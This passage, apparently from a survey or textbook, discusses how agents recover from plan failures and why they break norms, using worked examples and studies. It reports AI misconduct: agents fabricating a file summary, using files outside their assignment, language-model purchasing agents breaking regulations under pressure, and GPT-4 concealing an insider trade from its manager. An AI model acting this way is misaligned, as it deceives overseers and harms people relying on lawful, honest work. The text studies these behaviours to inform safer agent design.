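The counts do not show how many of these traces are harmful. A thousand traces may differ only in the order in which the robot tried two harmless methods. The number of traces that break the specification would be more useful, but the formulas cannot give it because the trees contain no specification.

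### Repairing a plan or replanning

An agent with a planner can produce a new plan after a failure and is not restricted to the plans in its library. It can plan from scratch, treating its current situation as the start of a new problem, or repair the old plan by changing only what no longer works.

Whether an agent repairs its old plan or makes a new one matters most when other people have arranged their work around the old plan. Suppose a robot is due to visit docks 1 to 8 in order. When it reaches dock 3, the road to dock 4 closes. The robot can take a detour and keep the rest of its route, which adds 4 minutes, or visit the remaining docks in reverse order, starting with dock 8, which adds only 1 minute. A planner that minimizes time will choose the reversed route, and the robot will reach dock 8 long before the staff there expect it.

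Plan stability is the similarity of the new plan to the old one. A common measure counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. The smaller this count, called the distance, the more stable the new plan. If each drive between two places is one action, the detour removes one action and adds two, for a distance of 3. The reversed route removes five drives and adds five others, for a distance of 10.

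In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) experimentally compared plan repair with replanning from scratch. Their repair method, based on the existing planner LPG, adapts the old plan to the new circumstances. It produced plans closer to the originals than replanning did, and could also find them more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) likewise describes their method as producing new plans faster and with fewer revisions.

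However, repairing a plan is not generally faster than making a new one. In the worst case it is at least as hard, because the old plan may contain nothing useful. A repair method also may not find the working plan closest to the original. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* reports that no earlier system guaranteed finding the closest plan. It presents a method that does, by translating the repair problem into a form that an ordinary planner can solve.

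A stable plan is easier to anticipate because people who know the old plan only have to learn what has changed. A supervisor who approved the round only has to review the detour. Other agents also benefit. For example, a second robot may have planned to use the road between docks 5 and 6 when the first is elsewhere. The detour shifts the timetable by only a few minutes, whereas the reversed route could bring the two robots head-on.

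The designer can make stability part of the planner's objective by adding a penalty for each changed action. The reversed route saves 3 minutes, or 15 units, but changes 7 more actions, so any penalty above about 2.1 units per action keeps the robot on its familiar route. If the detour added 20 minutes, the reversed route would save 95 units, and the penalty would have to exceed 13.6 units per action to keep the robot on the familiar route. A planner with such a high penalty would keep a poor plan after almost any disruption.

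Distance is also a crude measure of how much a change will disturb people, because it gives the same weight to an unnoticed change of road as to the removal of a delivery that someone is waiting for. If the robot has promised dock 8 a delivery at a certain time, the designer should write that promise into the specification, where a small saving cannot override it.

### An agent team that mostly did not replan

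Some designers avoid replanning altogether. In *LFC*, Cardoso, Ferrando and Papacchini (2020) describe their winning entry in the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest. Two teams of ten agents moved around a grid, collected blocks and assembled them into patterns. Each agent could see only five cells away and had to choose an action every four seconds. The map kept changing as blocks moved and obstacles appeared or vanished.

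To cross the grid, an LFC agent called a planner for a path to a point within its view, then followed it in what Cardoso and colleagues call "a rather blind fashion". If a move failed, the agent recorded that it had not moved, to keep track of its distance from the destination, and went on to the next action in the plan. It ignored the failure of any other action.

The team had two reasons for not replanning. Replanning would take a lot of computing time, and the changing map could soon make the new plan wrong too. The agent would also still get closer to its destination unless every action in the plan failed. Both reasons depend on the task. Missing a step on a grid usually does little harm, but ignoring a failed payment and sending the customer a receipt makes things worse.

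If the planner found no path, the agent took a single step and tried again, assuming that its move and other changes in the world would let the planner find one. In the only round LFC lost, an opposing agent stood on the cell that an LFC agent was trying to reach and did not leave. The LFC agent moved back and forth until its programmers reconnected the whole team at step 190 of 500. Reconnecting erased everything the agents had learned, and they needed almost 100 steps to rebuild their maps.

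LFC's attempts to add recovery were no more successful. In the last few days before the contest, the team wrote a procedure for recovering from failed tasks. During the first match, an important agent sometimes stopped acting after a delivery, and the programmers suspected the new procedure. They switched it off, but the fault continued, and the agents could no longer recover from other failures. In a later match, one agent got stuck in a loop and never recovered, but the team already had enough points to win the round.

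LFC won seven of its nine rounds, but this does not show that replanning less was the better choice. Nobody ran the same team with replanning switched on, and Cardoso and colleagues attribute the team's success to several features, including how the agents merged their maps.

### Changing a plan before it fails

An agent can also change its plan before anything has failed. *Improving plan execution robustness through capability aware maintenance of plans* (White, Tate and Rovatsos, 2017) presents CAMP-BDI, a design whose agents keep checking whether later steps in their plans still look safe. In the motivating example, a truck plans to reach M through F, but the road from F to M floods during the journey. A truck that reacts only to failure would drive to F, fail to get through and have to go back. A CAMP-BDI truck can change its route earlier, while another road is still convenient.

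For this, the agent needs to know more about its actions than their preconditions and effects. A designer cannot list every danger as a precondition, because the agent would then rarely be allowed to act. White and colleagues therefore add a confidence function, which estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how well an action will go in a given situation. A partly flooded road might satisfy the preconditions for driving but lower the confidence to 0.4.

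The agent works through its plan in order, predicting the situation in which each action will take place and estimating a confidence for each. It can judge the plan by the lowest confidence or by an average. If three actions have confidences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the lowest is 0.4 and the simple average is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would change its plan under the first rule and keep it under the second. White and colleagues also allow the agent to give earlier actions more weight, because its predictions about later ones are less certain.

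White and colleagues tested CAMP-BDI in a simulated transport environment against agents that replanned after failures. CAMP-BDI achieved more of its goals when a failure could leave an agent damaged or badly placed. As such damage became more likely, its advantage grew and it needed fewer calls to the planner for each goal achieved. Anticipating failures helps less when they do little harm, and the researchers recommend combining their method with ordinary recovery.

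The environment was similar to the example that motivated the design. A programmer also has to supply the confidence estimates for basic actions or derive them from past records, and an agent with poor estimates could leave good roads for no reason. Even with accurate estimates, an agent may puzzle observers by changing course while everything still appears to be working. If the agent recorded the threatened step and its confidence estimate, a supervisor could see why the truck turned off early.

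### Language-model agents after a failure

A language-model agent usually has no library of recovery plans. When a command fails, the surrounding software adds the error message to the record of the task, and the model produces another command. Unless the software blocks repeated attempts, the agent can issue the failed command again and again. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that a BDI agent would have infinitely many possible traces if it returned to a goal after each failure without tracking which plans it had tried.

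A language model can learn from the earlier attempts in its record and try something else, but the record can also mislead it. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, earlier mistakes led some models to make more. Those experiments used simple execution tasks, not broken tools, so they are only indirect evidence about how agents recover.

Workarounds are the more serious difficulty. A BDI agent can fall back only on plans that somebody wrote, whereas a language-model agent with command-line access can fall back on anything the command line permits. In two of the specification-gaming cases, the agent kept going when the intended approach failed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary for an empty file, and Claude Opus 5, after protein designs failed, used a colleague's file that was outside its assignment.

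The researchers set up both situations to see whether the agents would take a shortcut. The cases therefore show what an agent may do after a failure, but not how often agents do this in everyday work. They also make plan failure harder to separate from deliberate violation, since an agent might not start breaking rules until the permitted methods have failed.

### Limiting what recovery can do

A designer can limit retries according to how likely the fault is to pass. Suppose the door has rusted shut in 2% of runs, and in the rest each push independently fails one time in ten. The probability that the door has rusted shut is then 17% after one failed push, 67% after two and 95% after three. The robot should therefore push two or three times and then do something else.

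Before retrying, the agent should check whether the first attempt really failed. If a payment system does not respond in time, the payment may still have gone through, and a second attempt could pay the supplier twice. The designer can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the system reject duplicates.

The designer can also limit the total number of failures before the agent hands the task to a person. For the robot's small tree, with a 5% chance that any action fails, the options compare as follows:

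| Failure handling | Possible traces | Successful deliveries without help |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first failed action | 14 | 85.7% |
| Stop at the second failed action | 58 | 98.2% |
| Try every remaining plan | 162 | 99.0% |

Stopping at the second failure keeps most of the benefit of recovery with about a third as many traces. A person would have to step in about once in 55 runs. The best limit will differ for other trees. If failures share a cause, such as a flat battery, later attempts would be less useful than calculated here.

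Even when an agent's attempts are limited, any one of them can be unacceptable. Winikoff and Cranefield distinguish successful behaviour from correct behaviour with the example of a traffic controller that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. A fallback plan can also achieve its goal incorrectly, especially if the designer checked only the agent's usual plan. The designer should check each fallback against the whole specification, starting from the situations a failed plan might leave.

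Nobody can list in advance all the fallbacks a language-model agent might try, so its designer has to restrict the files, accounts and networks it can reach. Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop can also help. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested one such option, permission to skip unsolvable tasks.

Stopping is useful only if somebody notices. In the round that LFC lost, a sudden change to the map disabled the agent that assembled the blocks, and the programmers took about 100 steps to recognize the problem. They restarted the team at step 408, too late to catch up. An agent that hands over a task should therefore alert someone at once and report which step failed, what it has tried since and what it has left half done. It also needs a safe place to wait, because a robot that stops in the shared aisle gets in everyone else's way.

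## Why an agent breaks a norm on purpose

An agent can break a rule even when nothing has gone wrong. The warehouse robot's model is accurate, the door opens, and a compliant plan exists, but the robot still drives into the occupied aisle because it finishes sooner that way.

Designers wanted agents to be able to break norms on purpose. In the late 1990s, researchers on multi-agent systems began to describe agents that store norms as information they can reason about. Such an agent can learn a norm from others, adopt it, and take it into account when choosing goals and plans. It can also decide to violate the norm, and the researchers argued that intelligent violations could be useful.

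Violations can be useful because nobody can write rules that fit every situation. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog that must obey its user. The user tells it to cross because the pedestrian light is green, but the robot detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. A robot that could not disobey would lead its user into the road. However, the ability to weigh a rule against a user's life also lets an agent weigh rules against minor gains, such as saving a minute of driving time.

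### Planning with a price on each norm

The planner in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* evaluates both plans that follow norms and plans that break them, and penalizes each plan for its violations. In the paper's example, a software agent proposes plans to people responding to an earthquake.

Each norm consists of a type (obligation or prohibition), the action that activates it, the action it targets, a deadline and a penalty. For example, ⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩ forbids the agent from building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5. The time limit starts when the activating action ends, so if the agent starts detecting the shock at time 3 and this takes 1 unit, the ban lasts until time 7. A second norm obliges the agent to stop distributing water within 2 time units of detecting poison in it, with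 a penalty of 10.

The agent also has two goals. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. The utility of a plan π is the value of the goals it achieves minus the penalties for the norms it violates:

Utility(π) = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n)

Here g ranges over the goals that π achieves and n over the norms it violates. Suppose stopping the water in time would prevent the hospital from opening, and that the agent can build the shelter either immediately or after the ban ends.

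| Plan | Goals achieved | Penalties | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the water, build the shelter later | Camp (18) | 0 | 18 |
| Keep the water running, build the shelter later | Both (43) | 10 | 33 |
| Keep the water running, build the shelter at once | Both (43) | 15 | 28 |

The planner chooses the second plan. It keeps the norm about the shelter, because waiting does not reduce the plan's value, and breaks the norm about the water. The hospital therefore opens with poisoned water, even though the agent calculated correctly. To prevent this, the designer would have to set the penalty above 25, the value of the hospital, because the planner has no other information about how bad the violation is.

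The planner also cannot choose to do nothing, because a sequence of actions counts as a plan only if it achieves at least one goal. If the camp were the only goal and every way of organising it incurred penalties of 20, the best plan would have a utility of −2, and the planner would still recommend it. The people who receive the plan could reject it, but an agent that acts on its own plans has nobody to reject them.

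*Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, describes an agent that decides which norms to obey while it fills in the details of an existing plan. In this system, an obligation restricts how the agent performs an action but does not require the action. In the paper's example, an agent planning a refugee camp can clear the site itself or have another organisation clear it. If a norm limits where the agent itself may clear land, the agent can have the other organisation clear a site outside those limits and build there. This avoids the norm without breaking it, so the choice would not appear in a record of violations. The method can also treat the use of a permission as a disadvantage. For example, an agent permitted to build the camp unusually far away might still lose the trust of others if it did.

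The N-2APL agents that Alechina, Dastani and Logan designed may also violate a norm and accept the sanction, but they compare ranks instead of amounts.

### Selective violation in Nu-BDI

A BDI agent usually chooses among prewritten plans, which may predate the current norms. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues present Nu-BDI, which checks the applicable plans against the norms before the agent commits to one. The agent simulates each plan step by step, because its own actions can bring norms into force.

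In their example, area 1 floods. The agent has a plan to isolate the area, evacuate its people to another area, and send in emergency crews from a third. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which activates a ban on evacuating anyone to area 2. The agent is also obliged to send the crews from nearby, which here means no farther than area 4. It can fill in the plan in six ways. Each norm it fulfils adds 1 to the score, and each norm it violates subtracts 1.

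| Evacuate to | Crews from | Ban on area 2 | Obligation to send crews from nearby | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Broken | Met | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Broken | Met | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Broken | Missed | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Kept | Met | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Kept | Missed | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Kept | Missed | 0 |

The agent chooses the fourth option and breaks no norm. If areas 3 and 4 have no room for evacuees, only the first three options remain. An agent that treats norms as unbreakable would then abandon the evacuation. The Nu-BDI agent sends people to area 2 and takes the crews from area 3 or 4, so it breaks the ban but meets its obligation.

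The full formula also includes a base utility for what the plan achieves. If evacuating people to area 2 were worth 3 units more than evacuating them to area 3, the agent would break the ban even though a compliant option was available. A designer can prevent this by giving no credit for goals or fulfilled norms and rejecting any plan with a negative score, but the agent would then be unable to achieve some goals. A milder measure limits the number of violations a plan may contain.

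For simplicity, the formula gives every violation the same weight. An agent that sends people into an unsafe area therefore gets the same score, 0, as one that sends crews from slightly too far away. The design also assumes that every action succeeds, so the agent does not anticipate violations that a failed step would cause.

A violation may leave little evidence. In the first option, the arrival of the crews makes area 2 safe again and the ban expires. Someone who inspected only the final situation would find people in a safe area and no ban in force. Only the agent's record would show that it had sent them there while the area was unsafe.

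### When a violation pays

The earthquake planner applies the full penalty to every violation, as if all violations were detected. In practice, some go unnoticed. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) traces the classic economic account of such cases to Gary Becker's 1968 work. In this account, a rational agent violates a norm when the gain G exceeds the expected sanction, which is the probability of detection p multiplied by the sanction S: G > p × S.

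The warehouse robot can drive through the occupied aisle to dock A in 4 minutes and reach dock B at minute 8. Its best compliant plan finishes at minute 9, so the violation saves one minute, worth 5 units. Suppose the fine for entering the aisle is 20. If the warehouse detects 20% of violations, the expected fine is 4 and the robot enters the aisle. If it detects 30%, the expected fine is 6 and the robot stays out. The two options are equally good at 25%.

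This threshold depends on how good the compliant alternatives are, so it can move without any change to the rule or the fine.

| Situation | Gain from entering the aisle | Detection rate needed to deter the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original timetable | 5 | Above 25% |
| Door jams one time in ten, missed deadline costs 50 | 11.5 | Above 57.5% |
| Parcel A due at minute 8 instead of minute 10 | 15 | Above 75% |

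When the door sometimes jams, the best compliant plan takes 9.3 minutes on average and has a 10% chance of missing the deadline. Entering the aisle then saves 1.3 minutes, worth 6.5 units, and avoids an expected penalty of 5. The risk of plan failure therefore gives the robot a stronger reason to break the rule on purpose. If a manager shortens the deadline by two minutes, the only compliant plan is the detour, which finishes at minute 11. Entering the aisle then saves 3 minutes, which triples the robot's gain from breaking the rule.

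The robot decides using its estimate of the detection rate, which may be wrong. If it assumes 20% when the true rate is 30%, it will enter the aisle and lose 1 unit on average each time. The condition also includes no reason to stay out except the fine. If the planner also weighed the safety of people in the aisle, it would subtract the expected harm to them from the gain, and the robot might comply even without a fine.

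### What competition adds

Suppose two delivery firms compete for the same customers, and nobody enforces the aisle rule. Each firm decides whether its robots will follow the rule. The first number in each cell is firm 1's profit and the second is firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 complies | Firm 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 complies** | 15, 15 | 8, 20 |
| **Firm 1 violates** | 20, 8 | 13, 13 |

If firm 2 complies, firm 1 earns 20 by violating and 15 by complying. If firm 2 violates, firm 1 earns 13 by violating and 8 by complying. Violation is therefore dominant, because it earns firm 1 more whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2 faces the same choice, so both firms violate and earn 13 each, although each would have earned 15 if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

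A violation earns a firm 5, as it does for the single robot, but it also takes 7 from the rival. When both firms violate, each gains 5 and loses 7, a net loss of 2. Each firm has reasoned correctly about its own choice, so better reasoning would not help either avoid this loss. A firm that complies while its rival violates earns only 8. If it needs at least 10 to stay in business, it must break the rule or close, so only firms that break the rule will remain.

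An expected fine of 6 would make compliance dominant, because a firm would earn 15 by complying and 14 by violating if its rival complied, and 8 by complying and 7 by violating if its rival violated. An expected fine of 4 would leave both firms worse off than no fine, because violation would still be dominant and each firm would end up with 9.

Firms that meet repeatedly may comply without any fine. Suppose each firm complies until the other violates, then violates in every later round. A firm that violates first gains 5 once and loses 2 in each round after that. Compliance is worthwhile if the probability of another round is at least 5/7, or about 71%. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other has done.

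### A purchasing agent and an expensive rule

Okamoto and colleagues tested how language models respond to a rule that is costly to follow. They set up 12 models, one at a time, as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat system. Its instructions were to watch costs and delivery times, and an employee asked it to choose a vendor for toner cartridges. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800 and delivered in 2 days. The cheapest vendor with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and delivered in 7 days.

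The instructions also described a state regulation on purchases over $1,000. The researchers varied its wording and its enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times. The wording either told the company to use certified vendors, mentioned the regulation neutrally, or added that following it was optional. The instructions either mentioned no fine or described one, ranging from $2,400 with an unlikely audit to $7,200 with a likely audit.

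Breaking the rule saves $2,400. A violation therefore pays under the smallest fine unless detection is certain, and under the largest fine only if the probability of detection is below one third.

Across all the combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the least compliant model to 89.5% for the most compliant. These averages include the optional wording, so some of the choices that Okamoto and colleagues counted as non-compliant broke no rule. The results for the command are clearer. Here are the compliance rates of five of the models, in percent:

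| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

The small fine lowered compliance. According to the deterrence condition, a fine can fail to deter but should never make a violation more attractive. Gemini 3 Flash followed the command 100% of the time when nobody mentioned a fine, 34% of the time with the small fine, and 100% of the time with the largest. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study in which daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of a service.

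The experiment allows another explanation, because the message about the small fine also said that an audit was unlikely. A model told nothing about enforcement may have assumed that breaking a law would have serious consequences, then lowered that estimate after reading the message. Its behaviour would then fit the deterrence condition after all. Telling the models about the fine without mentioning audits would help separate the two explanations. The effect was also not universal, since five of the 12 models followed the command every time despite the small fine. With 25 runs per combination, differences of a few percentage points mean little.

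News about other companies had a large effect on some models. When the researchers added that a similar company had been fined, compliance under the neutral wording and the small fine rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. The deterrence condition does not easily explain this. The small fine only equals the saving, so even near-certain detection would not make compliance cheaper. The models may have counted other costs, such as damage to the company's reputation, or taken the news as a sign that the rule was serious. News that another company had escaped an audit reliably reduced compliance in only two models. The agents learned about other companies but did not compete with them, so these experiments do not directly test the two-firm game.

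Pressure from inside the company also lowered compliance. When a manager had authorised the assistant to use any vendor, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. A board policy that put cost first cut five models' compliance to between 0% and 4%, whatever the fine.

An urgent deadline was the employee's most effective tactic. Under the neutral wording and the small fine, no model complied with the law more than 9% of the time when given one. For some models this was hardly a change, since Grok 4.1 Fast complied only 8% of the time without a deadline, but others had been among the most reliable. Okamoto and colleagues then instructed the assistant to follow the law whatever the user asked. Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100% compliance, GPT-OSS-120B reached 45%, and three models stayed at zero.

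The employee's deadline may change the assistant's task as well as help persuade it. A certified vendor needs at least a week, so if the cartridges have to arrive sooner, no compliant purchase can meet the deadline. The assistant then faces conflicting requirements, like the warehouse robot that must reach dock A by minute 6.

In 96% of 6,743 non-compliant answers, the assistant mentioned the regulation, either explaining why it was setting the rule aside or naming the rule and recommending an uncertified vendor anyway. These assistants had not overlooked the rule, although their stated reasons may not be what produced their choices. The share of non-compliant answers that left the regulation out ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models. It was highest for Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, two of the most compliant models, so a model that rarely breaks the rule may still be harder to audit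 when it does.

### Task success and compliance under pressure

The purchasing experiment tests one decision and one rule. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer tasks. Its benchmark, MAC-Bench, contains 4,128 scenarios based on 847 rules from privacy laws, the EU's AI Act and security standards. For example, an agent might have to prepare a report on a department's salaries without reading data it has no permission to use.

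Language models build most of the test. One extracts rules from the legal texts, another rewrites the request to put the agent under pressure, and a third creates the simulated databases, servers and files where the agent works. An auditor then checks the trace of the whole run for violations, which may include steps the agent left out, such as encrypting a file.

The compliance score is 100% minus the average severity of violations, where serious rules carry more weight. A score of 35% therefore does not mean that 35% of the runs were free of violations. In the main test, the agents worked in teams under a hierarchical framework called AutoGen, and the request combined a senior person's authority with a tight deadline. These are the results for five of the 12 models:

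| Model | Tasks completed | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3 | 91.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3% | 18.2% |

Claude 3 had the highest compliance score of the models tested. Llama 3.1 8B was among the weakest on both success and compliance, so the two did not simply trade off. When Zhao and colleagues gave six models neutral requests, every model scored above 94% for compliance, so the low scores are not mainly due to an inability to follow the rules.

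They also applied each kind of pressure separately. Appeals to authority, such as a claim that the chief executive had approved an exception, lowered the average compliance score by 49 points. Vague instructions lowered it by 38, urgency by 35 and personal appeals by 29. Okamoto and colleagues found urgency more effective than an employee's claims of authority, but both results may hold. A purchasing assistant may doubt an employee who claims a special exemption and still defer to a manager's standing authorisation or a board policy.

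The way a team divides its work may matter as much as the pressure. With GPT-4o, a single agent that alternated between reasoning and acting scored 72.1% for compliance and completed 88.5% of its tasks. The hierarchical team scored 38.5% and completed 96.8%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that responsibility becomes diffuse when each agent sees only its own part of the task. One agent writes a database query, another uses the result, and neither considers whether the team is allowed to have the data. If this is correct, some of the violations are oversights that no agent decided to commit. The audit examines only what the agents did, so it cannot settle whether they broke the rules on purpose.

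The benchmark measures strategic rule-breaking by the "Machiavellian gap", the absolute difference between the fall in compliance under pressure and the fall in task success. An agent that keeps completing its tasks but loses 60 points of compliance has a gap of 60, and so does an agent that refuses every improper request, keeps its compliance score and loses 60 points of success. For the main test, Zhao and colleagues instead report success minus compliance, which distinguishes the two agents.

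### Whether "malicious" is the right word

"Malicious" suggests an intention to harm, and the warehouse robot has none. It enters the aisle to save a minute and would do the same if the obstruction were a stack of empty boxes. It still endangers people in the aisle because it is indifferent to them.

Slavkovik and colleagues define disobedience as intentional norm violation and divide it into four types, each of which calls for a different response.

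| Type | Example | Attitude to being observed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Prefers to avoid it | Sanction |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Indifferent | Waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images to promote breast-cancer checks | Wants it | Sanction, and consider reforming the norm |
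| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich | Wants it | Sanction, and ignore when considering reform |

The deterrence condition applies only to direct violation. The taxi with the sick passenger would speed even if it were certain to be detected, because it expects the authorities to accept its reason. Activists and trolls want their violations to be seen, so better detection does not discourage them. Trolling is closest to what people usually mean by "malicious", but even then the car's owner is the one who holds the law in contempt.

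The classification assumes that an agent can give reasons for what it did, but those reasons may be false. A taxi that was only in a hurry could claim its passenger was ill, so whoever decides on the sanction needs evidence of the emergency, such as a hospital record, as well as the taxi's explanation.

Agents may also break a norm because somebody with apparent authority told them to. The purchasing assistant had a manager's authorisation and did what its organisation seemed to want. The purchase was still illegal, because the manager could not set aside a state regulation. But calling the assistant malicious would draw attention away from the manager, and changing the assistant alone may not solve the problem.

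Training can produce the same behaviour without any instruction to break a rule. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that language models learn both to respect laws and social norms and to help the user, and that these goals can conflict. In their experiment, saving the company money is a way of being helpful. They did not test this explanation, and the developers' descriptions of how they trained the models did not predict which ones complied. The before-and-after comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues are more direct evidence that training matters, although they measured specification gaming, not violations of an explicit legal rule.

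Non-compliant answers also often became compliant when the employee just asked the purchasing assistants to double-check, though GLM 4.7 Flash tended to persist in its violations. Most models kept compliant answers 80% to 100% of the time when asked the same thing. An agent determined to do harm would be unlikely to change course after such a mild request.

Concealment is a stronger reason for suspicion. Okamoto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader under pressure to improve its results. It made an illegal trade on inside information, then hid the real reason from its manager when it reported the trade. Even this agent may not have wanted to hurt anyone. But its manager could not learn the reason from the report, whereas a supervisor who reads a purchasing assistant's answer will usually find the rule the assistant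 set aside.

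## Preventing and sanctioning deliberate violations

The warehouse can keep the robot out of the occupied aisle with a gate (regimentation), or it can leave the aisle open and fine any robot it catches there (enforcement). The gate stops a robot whatever its reason for entering, even if its timetable wrongly lists the aisle as free. A fine deters a robot only if its planner takes the fine into account and estimates a high enough chance of detection.

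### What gates and fines cost

A gate also prevents entries that everyone would want. Suppose that in one run out of 200 the robot has a good reason to enter, such as a fire behind it, and would lose 400 units by staying out. The gate then causes an average loss of 2 units per run. Under a system of fines, the robot would enter even if it were sure to be fined, because the fine of 20 is far less than 400, and whoever writes the rule would not have to anticipate fires.

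With fines, however, some robots will still enter for gain, and they endanger people before anyone can penalize them. If each such entry does 100 units of harm and happens in 5% of runs, the harm averages 5 units per run, and the gate is the better choice. If it happens in only 1% of runs, the fine is better. A gate therefore suits rules that rarely need exceptions and whose violation does great harm.

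Enforcement also takes more organisation. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) divides it into detecting the act, judging whether it broke a norm, choosing a sanction and applying it. A central authority can do all this in a small system, but in a large, distributed one the agents may have to supervise one another.

Yan and colleagues propose a programming language that describes sanctions separately from norms, so that a sanction can depend on the circumstances. In their example, an agent called Alice has 3 seconds to meet an obligation. If she fails and is not in an emergency, she owes a fine, and a second agent, Bob, has 2 seconds to apply it. If Bob fails, the penalty is his removal from the system. Even a system of fines therefore depends on some regimentation, because enforcers need enforcement too and the chain of sanctions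 has to end with something that no agent can refuse, such as the system closing an account.

A designer can make fines less harsh by letting agents repair their violations. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) gives the example of littering in a plaza. Dropping litter violates one norm and activates a second, which imposes a fine only if the offender does not pick the litter up in time. The warehouse could similarly waive the fine for a robot that backs out of the aisle at once. This would spare a robot that entered by mistake, but one that entered to save a minute would gain nothing by backing out. Such a waiver would be unwise if the agent has already benefited from the violation, for example by reading a confidential file before deleting its copy.

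### Where a gate is impossible

Some outcomes that a designer wants to prevent are not actions an agent can choose. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traffic collisions. Drivers do not directly control whether they collide, so the designer has to regulate something they do control, such as their speed.

Dell'Anna and colleagues study how to find such a substitute from recorded traces. Given traces labelled good or bad, the task is to find a norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace does. Each norm has a condition that activates it, a state it forbids or requires, and a deadline. Finding a suitable norm is NP-complete, and so is finding the smallest change to an existing norm that makes it fit the data.

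A norm with a condition, a forbidden state and a deadline cannot always separate good traces from bad ones. Suppose a robot may pause at the entrance to the aisle for one instant but blocks traffic if it stays for two. The good and bad traces contain the same states in the same order, except that one state occurs twice in a row in the bad trace. No norm of this form can separate them, because it cannot specify how many times in a row a state may occur.

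A gate also doesn't help when the system cannot observe the facts a rule depends on. In the travel-expense example, the process cannot check whether a trip was customer-facing, so it cannot block a false claim. A fine would not work either without a way to check.

### Norms that remember the past

In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues (2022) represent norms as Mealy machines, automata that produce an output at each step. The machine reads the current state of the world and outputs a list of bans, each naming an agent and an action it may not take at that step. The agents then choose among their remaining actions.

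The machine has its own states, so its bans can depend on earlier events. To close the aisle to a robot after two alarms, it needs one state each for zero, one and two alarms. Alechina and colleagues mention norms against performing an experiment before ethical approval or making too many support requests within a fixed period. The current state of the world may not show whether the experiment was approved or how many requests an agent has made.

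Memory can also make a norm less restrictive. In the paper's running example, agent 1 can only wait, while agent 2 can wait or ask. Agent 1 has work at the next step if agent 2 asks, and rests if agent 2 waits. The designer wants agent 1 to have two steps of rest after every step of work.

A norm without memory can depend only on whether agent 1 is working or resting now. It has to ban asking in both cases, because a question during the first step of rest would prevent the second step. Agent 2 could then ask at most once, at the start. A norm with memory can ban asking for two steps after each question takes effect and then allow it again.

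Bans can even express obligations. In another example, several producers supply a group of consumers who take turns, and the norm bans every action that leaves out the consumer whose turn it is. Each producer in the model must choose a permitted action, so it has to serve that consumer. This does not work for a physical robot, because a gate can keep it out of the aisle but cannot stop it from standing still when it should deliver a parcel.

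### Synthesising norms automatically

Alechina and colleagues also give a method for constructing such norms. The designer supplies the actions available to each agent, the norms already in force and an objective. The method either finds a norm that achieves the objective or shows that none exists.

Objectives use the operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always", plus the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means the agents in group A have strategies that guarantee φ whatever the other agents do.

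For example, a hospital wants each ambulance to be able to park in its own place. For ambulance i, the objective is ⟨⟨i⟩⟩□(readyᵢ → ○parkedᵢ), which means that the ambulance can ensure that whenever it is ready to park, it is parked at the next step. A norm can give the ambulance this ability by banning all other vehicles from its place.

In a second example, the designer wants a group D of juvenile delinquents to be unable to organise a road race, so the objective is ¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩◇race. Banning everyone from driving fast would achieve this, but ambulances could then no longer exceed 20 miles an hour. If the designer adds to the objective that ambulances must be able to drive fast, banning only group D from driving fast satisfies both requirements.

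The race formula means only that the group cannot guarantee a race without the cooperation of other drivers. If the group needs two more drivers, the formula is true even when two others are eager to join. To rule out races altogether, the designer has to include every agent in the group.

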